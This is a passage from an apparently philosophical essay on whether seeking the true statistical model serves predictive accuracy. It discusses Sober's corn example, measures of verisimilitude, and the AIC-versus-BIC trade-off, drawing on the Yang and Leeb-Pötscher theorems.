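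This is right, and it removes any suggestion that accurate prediction requires self-deception. But it also separates the forecast from the hypothesis. If 0.5 isn't a claim about the coin, then choosing it isn't an attempt to say what the coin's bias is, and anyone who wants to know the bias still has to find it out. Dowe and colleagues would agree, since they regard prediction and inference as legitimate goals that can require different estimates. They don't offer minimum expected divergence as an account of approximate truth. In their view, an estimate is approximately true if its precision matches what the data warrant.

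### Is the reformulated principle trivial?

Sober considered a version of this defence in 1999. He imagined a realist who holds that scientists prefer (Null) because they want to be close to the truth, and who points out that they expect L(Null) to be closer to the true means than L(Diff). Sober agreed, and he repeated the concession in terms of KL divergence in his 2002 paper, ten years before Larski's thesis. But he replied, as he already had about significance tests, that the scientists are declining to reject a model they know is false.

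He also anticipated the consequence of this defence. He wrote in an appendix that if we define closeness to the truth so that it ranks hypotheses exactly as accuracy does, then perhaps we should agree with Nagel that the difference between the two goals is "merely verbal".

So Larski and Sober disagree less than the word "flawed" suggests, since they agree about what the rider should do. They differ over whether the policy they both favour should be called a search for truth.

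One reason to think it doesn't is that Larski's move also works for goals unrelated to truth. For any A whose highest possible value is fixed, minimising the expected shortfall from that value maximises expected A, as it did for Graham's conscientious rescuer. An investor who wants to be rich can minimise her expected shortfall from the best-performing share. She will often do so by buying a safer share that she knows won't perform best, and we would not normally say she was trying to pick the best performer.

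Fatollahi has a good answer to a similar charge of triviality. He explains the predictive success of scientific theories by their closeness to the truth in KL divergence, and admits that this might look tautological. He replies that closeness is a general tendency, while success is something that happened. Similarly, a coin's fairness explains why it landed heads about half the time in 1,000 tosses, and the fairness and the result are different facts.

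Larski can't use this answer. In Sober's argument, A is an average over possible data, so it is already a tendency. If we let A be the actual score on the next sample, we avoid the tautology, but the option with the least expected divergence no longer maximises A. If the coin lands heads on the next toss, a forecast of 0.8 will score better than one of 0.5, and a forecast of 1 will score better still.

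Another way to avoid triviality is to measure closeness to the truth independently of accuracy, but then the principle can be false. Suppose a coin lands heads 1% of the time. An estimate of 0 is closer to the true probability in absolute distance than an estimate of 0.1. But the estimate of 0.1 has a KL divergence of only 0.07, while the estimate of 0 has an infinite one, because it gives no probability to heads, which will eventually come up. Somebody who minimised absolute distance would therefore choose the worse predictor. If the divergence is KL, Larski's version of (*) is safe because it is nearly trivial. If it is some other measure, one has to show case by case that closeness and accuracy agree.

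### What "trying for the truth" means

The defender's best answer is that Larski hasn't replaced the goal, because expected closeness is what people always meant by trying for the truth. The researcher who wants the mean plant height in a single field measures ten plants and reports 60 inches, knowing that the mean is almost certainly not exactly 60. We still say she tried to find the true mean. We would say so even if she had chosen the instrument with the smallest average error over one that was occasionally perfect but usually wildly wrong. Nobody thinks she should have preferred the second instrument because only it could give her the exact truth.

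If this is how we normally use the phrase, then Sober's rider who boards a low-numbered bus at random is a caricature of a truth-seeker. Sober's own argument gives this answer some support. He says that truth and accuracy go together when we estimate a single mean, even though the estimate has no chance of being exactly true. He must therefore count a procedure that gets close to the truth as a way of seeking it.

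This answer is convincing for quantities that vary continuously, where every estimate is wrong and we can only go by how far off it is. It is much less convincing when there are only a few distinct possible values. Suppose a casino inspector knows that a machine is set to pay out on either 20% or 80% of plays, and her employer asks her which. If she answers "50%", she has given the figure with the least expected divergence, but she hasn't tried to answer the question. She could say 20%, or 80%, or that she doesn't know yet.

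The defender might therefore require a truth-seeker to consider only hypotheses that could be true, and to minimise expected divergence among those. This rule fits the inspector's case, but it brings back Sober's counterexample. A rider who may choose only among buses that could be the right one has to take a low-numbered bus, and a researcher who may choose only among models that could be true has to fit (Diff). Larski's reformulation gives good advice in these cases only because it lets people choose options they know are not T.

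The defence therefore does not seem to rescue (*). The principle Sober rejected was about looking for whatever maximises A, and Larski agrees that this is a mistake in the bus example. His replacement is sound advice for most people who want accurate predictions, including realists, but they can follow it without asking which hypothesis is true.

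## Replacing truth with closeness to the truth

A realist who wants to avoid the near-triviality of Larski's version of (*) can define closeness to the truth without mentioning prediction. She can then argue that scientists want theories close to the truth, that (Null) is sometimes closer than (Diff), and that a researcher who prefers (Null) is still pursuing truth.

Sober agrees with her about closeness, but replies that scientists who keep (Null) still decline to reject what they know is false. He adds that they would behave very differently if their goal were "merely to assign truth values to (Null) and (Diff)".

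The reply is weak against this realist, because she never said that the goal was merely to assign truth values. Fatollahi finds Sober's argument convincing as far as it goes but doubts that it would bother any actual realist. He says the argument compares the goals of accuracy and exact truth and leaves no place for approximate truth. That is a little unfair, since Sober discusses closeness to the truth in an appendix, but his main argument does concern exact truth.

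Closeness can therefore help (*) only if we can measure it independently of accuracy and it still tracks accuracy. Such a measure is hard to find.

### Comparing false theories

In 1963, Karl Popper tried to define closeness to the truth, or *verisimilitude*. As Hansen recounts in *Circling the Truth*, Popper defined theory B as closer to the truth than theory A if B entails every truth that A entails and at least one more, and entails no falsehood that A doesn't.

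In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently showed that no false theory can satisfy this definition. Suppose B is false and entails a truth that A doesn't. Since B is false, it also entails some falsehood. The conjunction of the two is a falsehood that B entails and A doesn't. Hansen's example is Copernicus, who held that the Earth goes round the sun, which is true, and that the planets move in perfect circles, which is false. The conjunction of these claims is false, and Ptolemy's theory doesn't entail it. So Copernicus's theory isn't closer to the truth than Ptolemy's on Popper's definition, although it was meant to be a clear example of progress.

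Popper's definition doesn't help with the corn example either. L(Null) and L(Diff) are both almost certainly false, and the definition never counts one false hypothesis as closer to the truth than another. The realist needs a measure that gives false hypotheses different distances from the truth.

### The two measures in Sober's appendix

Measures of verisimilitude usually reward content as well as truth, which seems to favour (Null). (Null) excludes every possible difference between the means except one, whereas (Diff) excludes only one and so is almost a tautology.

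Sober first tries measuring a model's distance from the truth by the average distance of its members. He assumes that each population's mean height is between 0 and 100 inches, so the difference between the means is between −100 and 100. If the true difference is a positive number d, then (Null)'s distance from the truth is d, because the only difference it allows is 0.

(Diff) includes every other value. If they all have equal weight, we can find their average distance from d by dividing the scale into three parts:

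- Half of the values are between −100 and 0, with an average distance of 50 + d.
- A share of d/200 are between 0 and d, with an average distance of d/2.
- The remaining share, (100 − d)/200, are between d and 100, with an average distance of (100 − d)/2.

Multiplying each share by its distance and adding the results gives

50 + d²/200

This exceeds d by (100 − d)²/200, which is never negative. So (Diff) is never closer to the truth than (Null), and the two tie only when d is 100. We know this before measuring any plants, but we need data to judge which model will predict better. The table below compares the distances with the expected squared errors for samples of ten plants and a standard deviation of 5 inches.

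| True difference, d | Distance of (Null) | Distance of (Diff) | Expected squared error with (Null) | Expected squared error with (Diff) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 inch | 1 | 50.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 8 inches | 8 | 50.3 | 34.5 | 5.0 |
| 60 inches | 60 | 68.0 | 1,802.5 | 5.0 |

This measure is independent of accuracy but doesn't track it. A scientist who used it would keep (Null) even if one population were five feet taller than the other.

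The result depends on weighting every member of (Diff) equally. Zero is the middle of the scale, and the middle of a range is never further from a target than the points in the range are on average. If we give equal weight only to differences between 0 and 2 inches, and the true difference is 1 inch, the average distance of (Diff) from the truth falls to 0.5 inches, less than (Null)'s distance of 1 inch.

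Vassend (2017), in *Foundations of Bayesian Instrumentalism*, makes a related point about nested models, where every member of the smaller model also belongs to the larger one. If a model is as close to the truth as its closest member, the smaller model can't be closer than the larger one. But if the larger model assigns most of its probability to members far from the truth, and the smaller one assigns higher probability to members near it, the smaller model with its probabilities is better. Vassend concludes that we should measure how close a model and the probabilities of its members, taken together, are to the truth. A realist who accepts this still has to say which probabilities a researcher should use, and if they come from the data, closeness will depend on the data too.

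Sober also considers a measure by the philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto that adds two penalties. One is the distance from the truth to the nearest member of the model, as a fraction of the whole scale, multiplied by a number p. The other reflects how widely the members are spread, from 0 for a single point to 1 for the whole scale, multiplied by a number q. Both numbers are between 0 and 1, with p representing how much the inquirer values truth and q how much she values content.

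(Null) is a single point at a distance of d from the truth, so it scores p·d/200. (Diff) includes the truth but covers practically the whole scale, so it scores q. Lower scores are better, and (Null) is therefore closer to the truth when

d < 200q/p

If the inquirer values truth and content equally, (Null) is closer to the truth however large the true difference is, since d can't exceed 100. If she values truth a hundred times as much as content, (Null) is closer only when the difference is below 2 inches.

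Two people who agree about every fact can disagree about which model is closer to the truth. Sober contrasts closeness to the truth with predictive accuracy, which depends only on the true difference, the variance and the way the samples are drawn. The contrast is weaker than he suggests, because measuring accuracy also involves a choice. People may care about the log-likelihood, the squared error or the largest possible error, and these can rank hypotheses differently.

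His other objection is better. A scientist could estimate d from the data and set p and q by convention, and the right convention might lead to the same model choices as AIC. But another convention could presumably match some rival rule, and the theory of verisimilitude doesn't determine which rule to follow.

AIC keeps (Null) when the observed difference is below 2σ/√n, so to match AIC the convention would have to set q/p equal to σ/(100√n). With a standard deviation of 5 inches, q would have to be about 1.6% of p for ten plants per field and about 0.3% for 250. A researcher would have to care only a fifth as much about content, relative to truth, because she had measured more plants. It is hard to see why she should, unless she is choosing her values to get accurate predictions.

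### Simulations linking success to verisimilitude

In *Realism versus Instrumentalism in a New Statistical Framework*, Mikkelson (2006) defends realism using the same statistical framework as Sober. He defines verisimilitude (closeness to the truth) and predictive success, and uses computer simulations to show how success depends on verisimilitude. He claims that it does so even in the kind of case Sober used to argue for instrumentalism.

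Such a dependence can hold without supporting (*). We can measure a hypothesis's closeness to the truth by adding up the squares of the errors, in inches, in its two means. If heights vary equally in both fields, the hypothesis with the smaller total always predicts better on average. Success therefore depends on closeness without exception, and we can measure that closeness without mentioning prediction.

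This is the best case for the realist, but it doesn't make fitting the true model good advice. In the earlier example with ten plants per field and a true difference of 1 inch, L(Null) is usually closer to the true means than L(Diff). Because success depends on closeness, the researcher should use (Null), even though she knows it is false.

Someone who writes a simulation also has an advantage over a researcher in a real field, because he has chosen the truth himself and can calculate how close each hypothesis is to it. The researcher has to estimate closeness, and AIC does this by estimating accuracy. Mikkelson's claim therefore supports a link between closeness and success, which a realist could use to explain why some hypotheses predict well. It doesn't support (*), which would require that looking for the truth is the best way to become accurate.

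Even in the corn example, the exact link between closeness and accuracy holds only if the two fields have the same variance. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 inch in the first field and 5 inches in the second. One hypothesis is wrong only about the first field's mean, by 1 inch, and another is wrong only about the second field's mean, by 4 inches. The first hypothesis is closer in inches, but its expected loss of log-likelihood is 1²/2, or 0.5, compared with 4²/50, or 0.32, for the second. An error of an inch matters more when the plants are nearly all the same height. We could allow for this by dividing each error by the standard deviation, but then we would be adjusting the measure of closeness to fit accuracy.

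### What predictive success shows about a theory

Realists also argue in the opposite direction, from success to truth. Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that realism is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle. According to this "no miracle argument", the best explanation of why our theories predict so well is that they are approximately true.

Fatollahi argues that closeness to the truth in KL divergence is enough to explain this success. Without such closeness, a theory's success would be an improbable coincidence, but a theory this close to the truth can still be wrong in several ways.

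A theory may be close to the truth in KL divergence only over a limited range. Suppose the true relation between two quantities is y = sin x, with normal errors of standard deviation 1, and the theory is y = x. When x is 0.1, the KL divergence is about 0.00000001. When x is 3, it is about 4.1. A scientist who had observed only small values of x would have an excellent theory with the wrong mathematical form. Similarly, Newtonian mechanics works for large objects moving much more slowly than light, and its success in the nineteenth century didn't show that it would work outside that range.

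A theory may also conceal causes. Suppose a quantity is the sum of two trigonometric functions, each representing the effect of a separate cause. A polynomial can approximate the sum very closely without revealing that there are two causes.

Small differences in a law's form can matter a great deal to its explanation. Newton rejected the theory that vortices cause gravity partly because he thought a vortex could act only on a planet's surface. Gravity would then be proportional to surface area, whereas he took it to be proportional to volume, and so to R³, the cube of the planet's radius. He sometimes favoured an elastic ether that acts on the whole body. Fatollahi points out that if the exponent were very slightly different from 3, the predictions would be almost the same but the ether explanation would seem to fail. If the law were R³ plus a tiny term, some further mechanism would have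 to produce that term.

Hansen meets the same difficulty when trying to use predictive accuracy to measure verisimilitude. Suppose scientists know that a system has three causes but have only a little data. AIC may favour a model with one cause, because it is likely to predict better. The model with all three seems closer to the truth, at least to a realist who wants science to identify causes. Hansen adds that with a very large data set, AIC may favour a model that includes something that affects only the errors of observation and doesn't cause the system's behaviour. Counting true causes therefore measures closeness to the truth independently of accuracy, but a model that does better on this measure won't reliably be more accurate.

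Realists may reply that closeness in KL divergence itself needs explaining. Psillos replied in this way to Arthur Fine, who had explained the success of theories by their reliability as instruments. Psillos found it hard to believe that this reliability was a brute fact, and proposed that it was based on approximate truth.

Fatollahi offers a different explanation. Scientists tend to replace theories with others that are simpler or fit the data better, and Akaike's results suggest that this brings them closer to the truth in KL divergence. This process works only if scientists don't have too many theories to choose from and some of those theories are already reasonably close to the truth. The realist can ask why scientists manage to think of such theories. Richard Boyd argued that scientists' judgements about which theories are worth considering depend on the theories they already hold, so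 those theories must be approximately true. Fatollahi replies that scientists kept Newton's concept of mass because simple hypotheses about mass fitted the data, which doesn't require the rest of Newton's theory to be true.

He admits that he doesn't fully know why some of our simple theories come close. It may be a brute fact, or evolution may have favoured concepts that are useful for prediction. The realist could still be right that success depends on getting the basic claims right, but she would need another argument to show it. Without one, someone who wants only accurate predictions has no reason to aim at getting those claims right.

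### When every candidate is false

Closeness to the truth has another use in statistics, where scientists often assign probabilities to hypotheses they know are false. In Vassend's example, meteorologists may model the relation between a tropical storm's lowest air pressure and its highest wind speed as a straight line, although they know the true relation isn't straight. Bayesians usually interpret the probability of a hypothesis as a degree of belief that it is true. On this interpretation, every line should have a probability of zero, and no amount of data could favour one line over another. In practice, statisticians give the lines positive probabilities.

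Vassend proposes interpreting these probabilities as degrees of belief that a hypothesis is the closest to the truth among the candidates. The probabilities can then add up to 1 even if all the candidates are false. But they depend on how we measure closeness, and Vassend thinks this should depend on our goals. An engineer designing a building to withstand storms might measure a line's distance from the truth by its largest error about wind speed. If she used its smallest error instead, any line that crossed the true curve would count as perfect, and she would have a reason to favour very steep lines, since these are more likely to cross it.

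Vassend thinks the smallest error is a poor measure of closeness to the truth. If the truth is among the candidates, it alone should count as closest, so that the new interpretation agrees with the usual one.

Jan Sprenger proposes instead that the probability of a false hypothesis is the probability it would have if one of the candidate hypotheses were true. Vassend replies that we would still have to decide which of the imaginary worlds where a candidate is true is most like our own. That decision involves the same kind of choice as measuring closeness to the truth.

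This interpretation explains how a scientist can use probabilities without believing any of the candidates. It also suggests another version of (*), in which T is the candidate closest to the truth instead of the truth itself. But this version is false too, even if the measure of closeness tracks accuracy perfectly.

Suppose the coin's bias is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, and the only available forecasts are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, all of which you know are wrong. The closest forecast in KL divergence is 0.1 if the true bias is 0.2, and 0.9 if it is 0.8. The divergence is 0.044 in either case. If you choose 0.9 when the true bias is 0.2, or 0.1 when it is 0.8, the divergence is 1.363.

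| Forecast | Probability of being the closest candidate | Expected divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.704 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.193 |
| 0.9 | 50% | 0.704 |

The best forecast is 0.5, even though you know it isn't the closest. Someone who tries to pick the closest candidate will choose 0.1 or 0.9 and make the same mistake as the rider who takes a low-numbered bus. Vassend's probabilities don't require anyone to choose that way, because a Bayesian can combine them with information about how bad each error would be. But each one is only the probability that a given candidate is the closest. To choose 0.5, you also have to consider how far off each forecast would be if it weren't the closest, which means minimising expected divergence, as Larski recommended.

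## Does searching for the true model cost accuracy?

In Sober's corn example, the researcher knows that (Diff) is true before she measures any plants, so the example doesn't tell us how well someone would do if they had to search for the true model, using a method that was good at finding it. Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, asks whether searching for the true model can also lead to the best estimates of the quantities a model describes. This is close to asking whether (*) holds in statistics.

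### Methods that find the true model

A method of choosing between models is *consistent* if the probability that it picks the true model tends to one as the data grow. When one true model contains another, *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) counts the smaller one as "the true model".

The best-known consistent method is the Bayesian Information Criterion, or BIC, which Schwarz proposed in 1978. It scores a model by

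log-likelihood of its likeliest member − (k/2) log N

where k is the number of adjustable parameters and N the number of observations. AIC subtracts only k, so BIC has the larger penalty once there are eight observations, and the gap widens as N grows. BIC is consistent if the true model is on the list, has a finite number of parameters and doesn't change as the data grow.

In *The AIC-BIC dilemma*, Song (2020) generated data from a cubic curve and used AIC and BIC to choose among polynomials of degree one to five. With ten observations, AIC selected the cubic in 47% of 1,000 trials and BIC in 52%. With 1,000 observations, these figures were 78% and 99%.

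This applies to the two fields only if we allow that their means may be exactly equal. Sober thinks this is absurd for corn, but exact equality makes sense in other cases. Hanti Lin's *Scientific Realism vs. Anti-Realism* discusses the physicist Jean Perrin, who compared two estimates of Avogadro's number, which measures how finely matter is divided. One came from the jittering of pollen particles in a fluid, the other from how the density of suspended particles falls with height. If atomic theory is true, the two quantities being estimated are exactly equal.

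BIC chooses (Diff) over (Null) when nd²/(4σ²) is greater than ½ log(2n), or

d² > 2σ² log(2n)/n

The standard error of d is √(2σ²/n), so BIC's threshold is √log(2n) standard errors, which is 1.7 with ten plants per field and 2.8 with 1,000. If (Null) is true, BIC's chance of wrongly selecting (Diff) falls from 8% to 0.6% between those sample sizes and tends to zero as n grows. AIC's threshold is √2 standard errors at every sample size. As Lin notes, AIC therefore selects a true (Null) only 84.3% of the time, however large the sample.

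With enough data, BIC also selects (Diff) when (Diff) is true. As the sample grows, its threshold rises when measured in standard errors but shrinks towards zero in inches, so any fixed difference eventually exceeds it.

### The error near the threshold

BIC rarely mistakes equal means for different ones because it is slow to accept small differences. Suppose the true difference is exactly at its threshold, so that δ² = 2σ² log(2n)/n. From the formulas for the corn, the expected error of (Null) is

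σ²/n + δ²/2 = (σ²/n)(1 + log 2n)

The expected error of (Diff) is 2σ²/n. If BIC keeps (Null), the researcher's expected error is therefore (1 + log 2n)/2 times what it would be if she always used (Diff). With 1,000 plants per field, the ratio is about 4.3. With a million, it is about 7.8, and it grows without limit as n increases.

At this difference BIC keeps (Null) only about half the time, since the observed difference is about as likely to fall above the threshold as below it. To assess the whole procedure, we have to average over all samples, whether or not BIC keeps (Null). The table gives the expected error of each criterion as a multiple of the expected error of always using (Diff). The standard deviation is again 5 inches, and "worst case" means the true difference at which BIC does worst for that sample size.

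| Plants per field, n | AIC, means equal | BIC, means equal | AIC, 1 inch apart | BIC, 1 inch apart | BIC, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 1.54 |
| 50 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.91 |
| 250 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 1.29 | 2.25 | 2.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 2.66 |
| 2,000 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.84 |

If the means are equal, BIC predicts better than AIC at every sample size. If they are an inch apart, BIC does slightly better with ten plants per field, much worse with 250, and equally well with 2,000, by which point it almost always selects the true model. But as the sample grows, BIC predicts poorly at other, smaller differences between the means, and its worst-case error relative to (Diff) keeps increasing. AIC's worst-case error is about 1.33 times that of (Diff) at every sample size.

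### The theorems of Yang and of Leeb and Pötscher

Yang proved that every consistent method has this weakness, judged by the standard of *minimax-rate optimality*. A method's worst-case error at a given sample size is its largest expected error under any hypothesis that might be true. The method is minimax-rate optimal if, as the sample grows, this error shrinks as fast as any method's could, up to a constant factor. The standard is fairly modest. Someone who always fits (Diff) meets it in the corn example, because her expected error is 2σ²/n whatever the true difference is.

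The theorem is about regression, where each observation is the value of an unknown function plus random error. Song sets out its conditions, with independent normal errors:

- The list of candidates includes two linear models, one of which contains the other.
- The larger model contains an effect that the smaller can't imitate at the observed points (the two are orthogonal there), and the average square of this effect stays between two positive constants as the data grow.
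- Some function in the smaller model belongs to no candidate except those that contain the whole of the smaller model.

Under these conditions, if a method is consistent, n times its worst-case expected squared error over the larger model tends to infinity. For a minimax-rate optimal method, this product stays bounded. AIC keeps it bounded when a model on the list is true and the number of candidates with m parameters grows at most exponentially in m.

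The two fields of corn show why the theorem holds. As the sample grows, a consistent method's chance of wrongly rejecting (Null) has to tend to zero, so its threshold, measured in standard errors, has to grow without limit. A true difference half as large as the threshold also grows without limit in standard errors, but the method almost always misses it. The squared error from ignoring the difference therefore becomes arbitrarily large compared with the variance avoided by not estimating it. A more sophisticated test doesn't help, because a threshold on the observed difference is already the best test for detecting a difference in a given direction at a given false-alarm rate.

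Yang shows that Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model's predictions by the model's probability, can't be minimax-rate optimal either. This is compatible with the proof that a mixture has the least expected divergence, because that proof averages over the hypotheses according to their probabilities, whereas Yang considers only the hypothesis under which the predictions are worst. Someone who thinks it very likely that the means are exactly equal can reasonably accept poor predictions in the unlikely case that they differ by a little less than she can detect.

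*Sparse Estimators and the Oracle Property, or the Return of Hodges' Estimator* (Leeb and Pötscher, 2007) extends the result beyond methods that first choose a model and then fit it. It covers any estimator that, with probability tending to one as the sample size n grows, reports a zero effect as exactly zero. The paper assumes a linear regression in which the errors are independent, with finite variance and a sufficiently smooth distribution, and the predictors keep varying independently enough to tell their effects apart. The worst-case squared error of such an estimator, multiplied by n, tends to infinity, while that of ordinary least squares remains bounded.

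Their proof relies on how hard it is to distinguish a small difference from none. If two populations differ by two standard errors, their samples look enough like samples from equal populations that a method which almost always reports "no difference" when the populations are equal will end up reporting it here too. BIC misses a difference of this size 39% of the time with ten plants per field, 78% with 1,000 and 96% with a million.

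A researcher who keeps to (Diff) and shrinks the observed difference, as in the reply discussed earlier, faces the same problem as someone who uses BIC if her shrinking rule also reliably reports zero when the means are equal.

Leeb and Pötscher also repeated a simulation by Fan and Li, who had tested an estimator of this kind on data with eight predictors, five of which had no effect. Fan and Li had used a single set of true effects, which happened to suit the estimator. When Leeb and Pötscher changed the effects slightly, the estimator could do worse than least squares. When they tuned it to find exact zeros, its worst-case performance relative to maximum likelihood got worse as the sample size grew.

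### How serious the conflict is

Casella and Consonni (2009), in *Reconciling Model Selection and Prediction*, think that the theorems give too much weight to unusual cases. They point out that Yang's proof depends on a true difference that shrinks as the sample grows, while staying many standard errors from zero and below the method's threshold. If the difference always exceeded the threshold by the same small proportion, the method would find it and the extra error would disappear. They call the troublesome values "extreme, even pathological", and show that consistency and minimax-rate optimality are compatible if we ignore them.

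They are right that no real field behaves like the sequence in the proof, since the difference between two populations doesn't shrink as researchers measure more plants. But a researcher usually has one sample of a fixed size, and the differences that cause trouble at that size are quite ordinary. With 250 plants per field, BIC's threshold is 1.1 inches, and a true difference of 1 inch would more than double her expected error. She can't rule this out without already knowing a lot about the difference she is trying to estimate.

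Some theorems about finding the true model assume that it contains no small effects. *Advances in Bayesian model selection consistency for high-dimensional generalized linear models* (2024), for example, uses a "beta-min" condition, which requires every non-zero effect in the true model to exceed a certain size. Their guarantee of finding the true model is a good reason to search for it if the researcher knows that effects in her field are either absent or large, but it doesn't apply if they may be small.

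*Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) describes a compromise, the switch distribution, which allows for a simple model predicting best at first and a more complex one later. The resulting method is consistent, and its predictions are within a factor of order log log n of the best rate, whereas BIC loses a factor of order log n. When n goes from 1,000 to a million, log n doubles from 6.9 to 13.8, but log log n rises only from 1.9 to 2.6. Yang's theorem still holds, but a consistent method can lose much less accuracy than BIC does.

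A researcher can also use the data to choose a criterion. *Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012) proposes an index of whether one model stands out clearly from its neighbours. If one does, BIC tends to give better estimates, and if not, AIC does. In the paper's simulations, AIC was much better for some truths with a finite number of parameters, and BIC could be much better for a truth with infinitely many. So we can't tell whether searching for the true model will help just from knowing that it is on the list.

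The conflict also arises in other problems. *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models* (2025) proves a corresponding result for mixture models, which a researcher might use to estimate how many populations a single batch of measurements comes from. There too, the worst-case error of a consistent method exceeds the lowest attainable worst-case error by an unbounded factor.

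### When the true model stays fixed

The theorems let the true hypothesis vary with the sample size. If it stays fixed and belongs to a model on the list, the long-run result is much more favourable to (*). BIC eventually picks the true model almost every time, and its extra error vanishes, as it does in the corn example with 2,000 plants per field and a difference of 1 inch. If the means are equal, BIC's error falls to about half that of (Diff), while AIC's remains at 79% of it.

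Lin explains how a method can have this virtue and still do badly in the worst case. Success is *pointwise* if, for each possible truth, some amount of data is enough, and *uniform* if one amount is enough for all of them. BIC finds the truth pointwise, but no method can do so uniformly when the question is whether a difference is exactly zero, because with any sample size, some nonzero differences are too small to detect. AIC's guarantee about how fast its errors shrink is uniform, and a researcher who doesn't know how large the true difference is may care more about this than about what would happen with unlimited data.

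The amount of data needed for the true model to predict best depends on how complicated the truth is. Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2018), in *Model Selection Techniques*, simulated series of numbers in which each value depended on earlier ones. When each value depended on the previous three, the true model predicted best at every sample size they tried, from 100 to 3,000. When each value depended on the previous ten, the true model predicted best with 2,000 or 3,000 observations, but not with 100 or 500, because it had too many parameters to estimate from so few observations.

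If no model on the list is true, BIC loses its main advantage. Lin cites Shibata's proof that AIC, unlike BIC, then predicts as well in the long run as the best model on the list. He also cites Shao's result that BIC is the better choice if one of the models is true.

### Predictions about new conditions

A long-run guarantee also depends on what stays the same between the old data and the new. *Variable Selection for Linear Regression Imputation in Surveys* (2026) considers how to fill in answers for people who didn't respond to a survey. It shows that choosing the model with a consistent criterion such as BIC adds no error in the long run, provided that neither the sampling nor the non-response changes how people's answers depend on what is known about them.

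When that kind of proviso fails, someone who has found the true model may have an advantage that tests on the old data don't reveal. Suppose nitrogen in the soil makes corn grow taller and also darkens its leaves. Nitrogen varies from plant to plant with a variance of 1, and each unit adds 2 inches of height. The researcher's soil measurements have an error variance of 1, but leaf colour tracks nitrogen with an error variance of 0.25. Apart from the scatter that neither measurement can predict, her expected squared error is 2.0 if she predicts height from the soil and 0.8 if she predicts it from colour. If she only wants accuracy under these conditions, she should use colour.

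Now a farmer sprays the leaves with a dye that darkens them by 2 units. The prediction from colour rises by 3.2 inches, but the plants are no taller, so its expected squared error rises from 0.8 to 11.0. The error of the prediction from soil is still 2.0. A researcher who knew that nitrogen, not colour, makes corn grow would trust the prediction from soil after the spraying, while one who had only compared the two predictions' past accuracy would wrongly choose the prediction from colour.

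The model based on colour may describe exactly how height and colour varied together before the spraying. But if she uses it to predict the effect of the dye, she is mistaken about what causes what.

However, new conditions don't always favour the true model. Suppose each extra unit of rainfall changes a plant's height by β inches, and past rainfall had an average squared deviation of 1. Ignoring rain adds β²x² to the researcher's expected squared error in a season when rainfall is x units from average. Estimating its effect from n plants adds x²σ²/n instead. Both errors are proportional to x², so whichever model predicts better in an ordinary season also predicts better in a drought.

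With a standard deviation of 5 inches, 25 plants and a β of 0.5, ignoring rain adds 0.25 to the expected squared error when x is 1, and estimating its effect adds 1. In a drought, when rainfall is four units below average, the figures are 4 and 16. The model that includes rain is true, but its predictions for the drought are much worse because the researcher has too little data to estimate the slope well. The dye case is different because the dye breaks a correlation that the more accurate model relied on, and more data from unsprayed fields would not have corrected that.

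### When to search for the true model

Lin proposes a framework that realists and instrumentalists can share. Each side poses a question, and we judge a method by whether it finds the true answer as the evidence grows, using the strongest standard of success achievable for that question. Realists ask which model is true, while instrumentalists ask which fitted model predicts best, so both are looking for a truth.

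Even if this means that a person who wants accuracy should aim at truth, as a defender of (*) might say, the truth in question is now a fact about accuracy, much as in Larski's version of (*). That fact gives the instrumentalist no reason to ask the realist's question.

Lin's framework is more useful for showing what the advice depends on. Perrin's problem is an extreme case. Atomic theory has a rival in which there are no atoms but the two values of Avogadro's number happen to coincide. Both theories make the same predictions about those values, so no measurement of them could distinguish the theories. A scientist who wants only those predictions neither gains nor loses by trying to find out which theory is true.

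Where the models do predict differently, we can compare the two searches as we compared the buses. Suppose a researcher with 250 plants per field thinks that the means are either exactly equal or 1 inch apart. According to the table, if they are equal, her expected error is 0.79 times that of (Diff) with AIC and 0.55 times with BIC. If they are 1 inch apart, it is 1.29 times with AIC and 2.25 times with BIC. She should therefore prefer BIC only if she is more than about 80% sure that the means are equal.

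With 2,000 plants per field, she would lose almost no accuracy by using BIC even if the means were an inch apart, so a much smaller chance of the means being equal would justify using it. For predictions under the conditions she has studied, (*) is sound advice if the true model is on her list and the effects it includes are large enough for her to detect with her data. If she wants to predict the results of an intervention, she may have reason to look for the true causes even when another model has predicted better so far, but she also needs enough data to estimate their effects. Perrin's theory gave him a reason to expect exact equality, but someone comparing two fields of corn has no such reason and, with 250 plants in each, would do better to use AIC.
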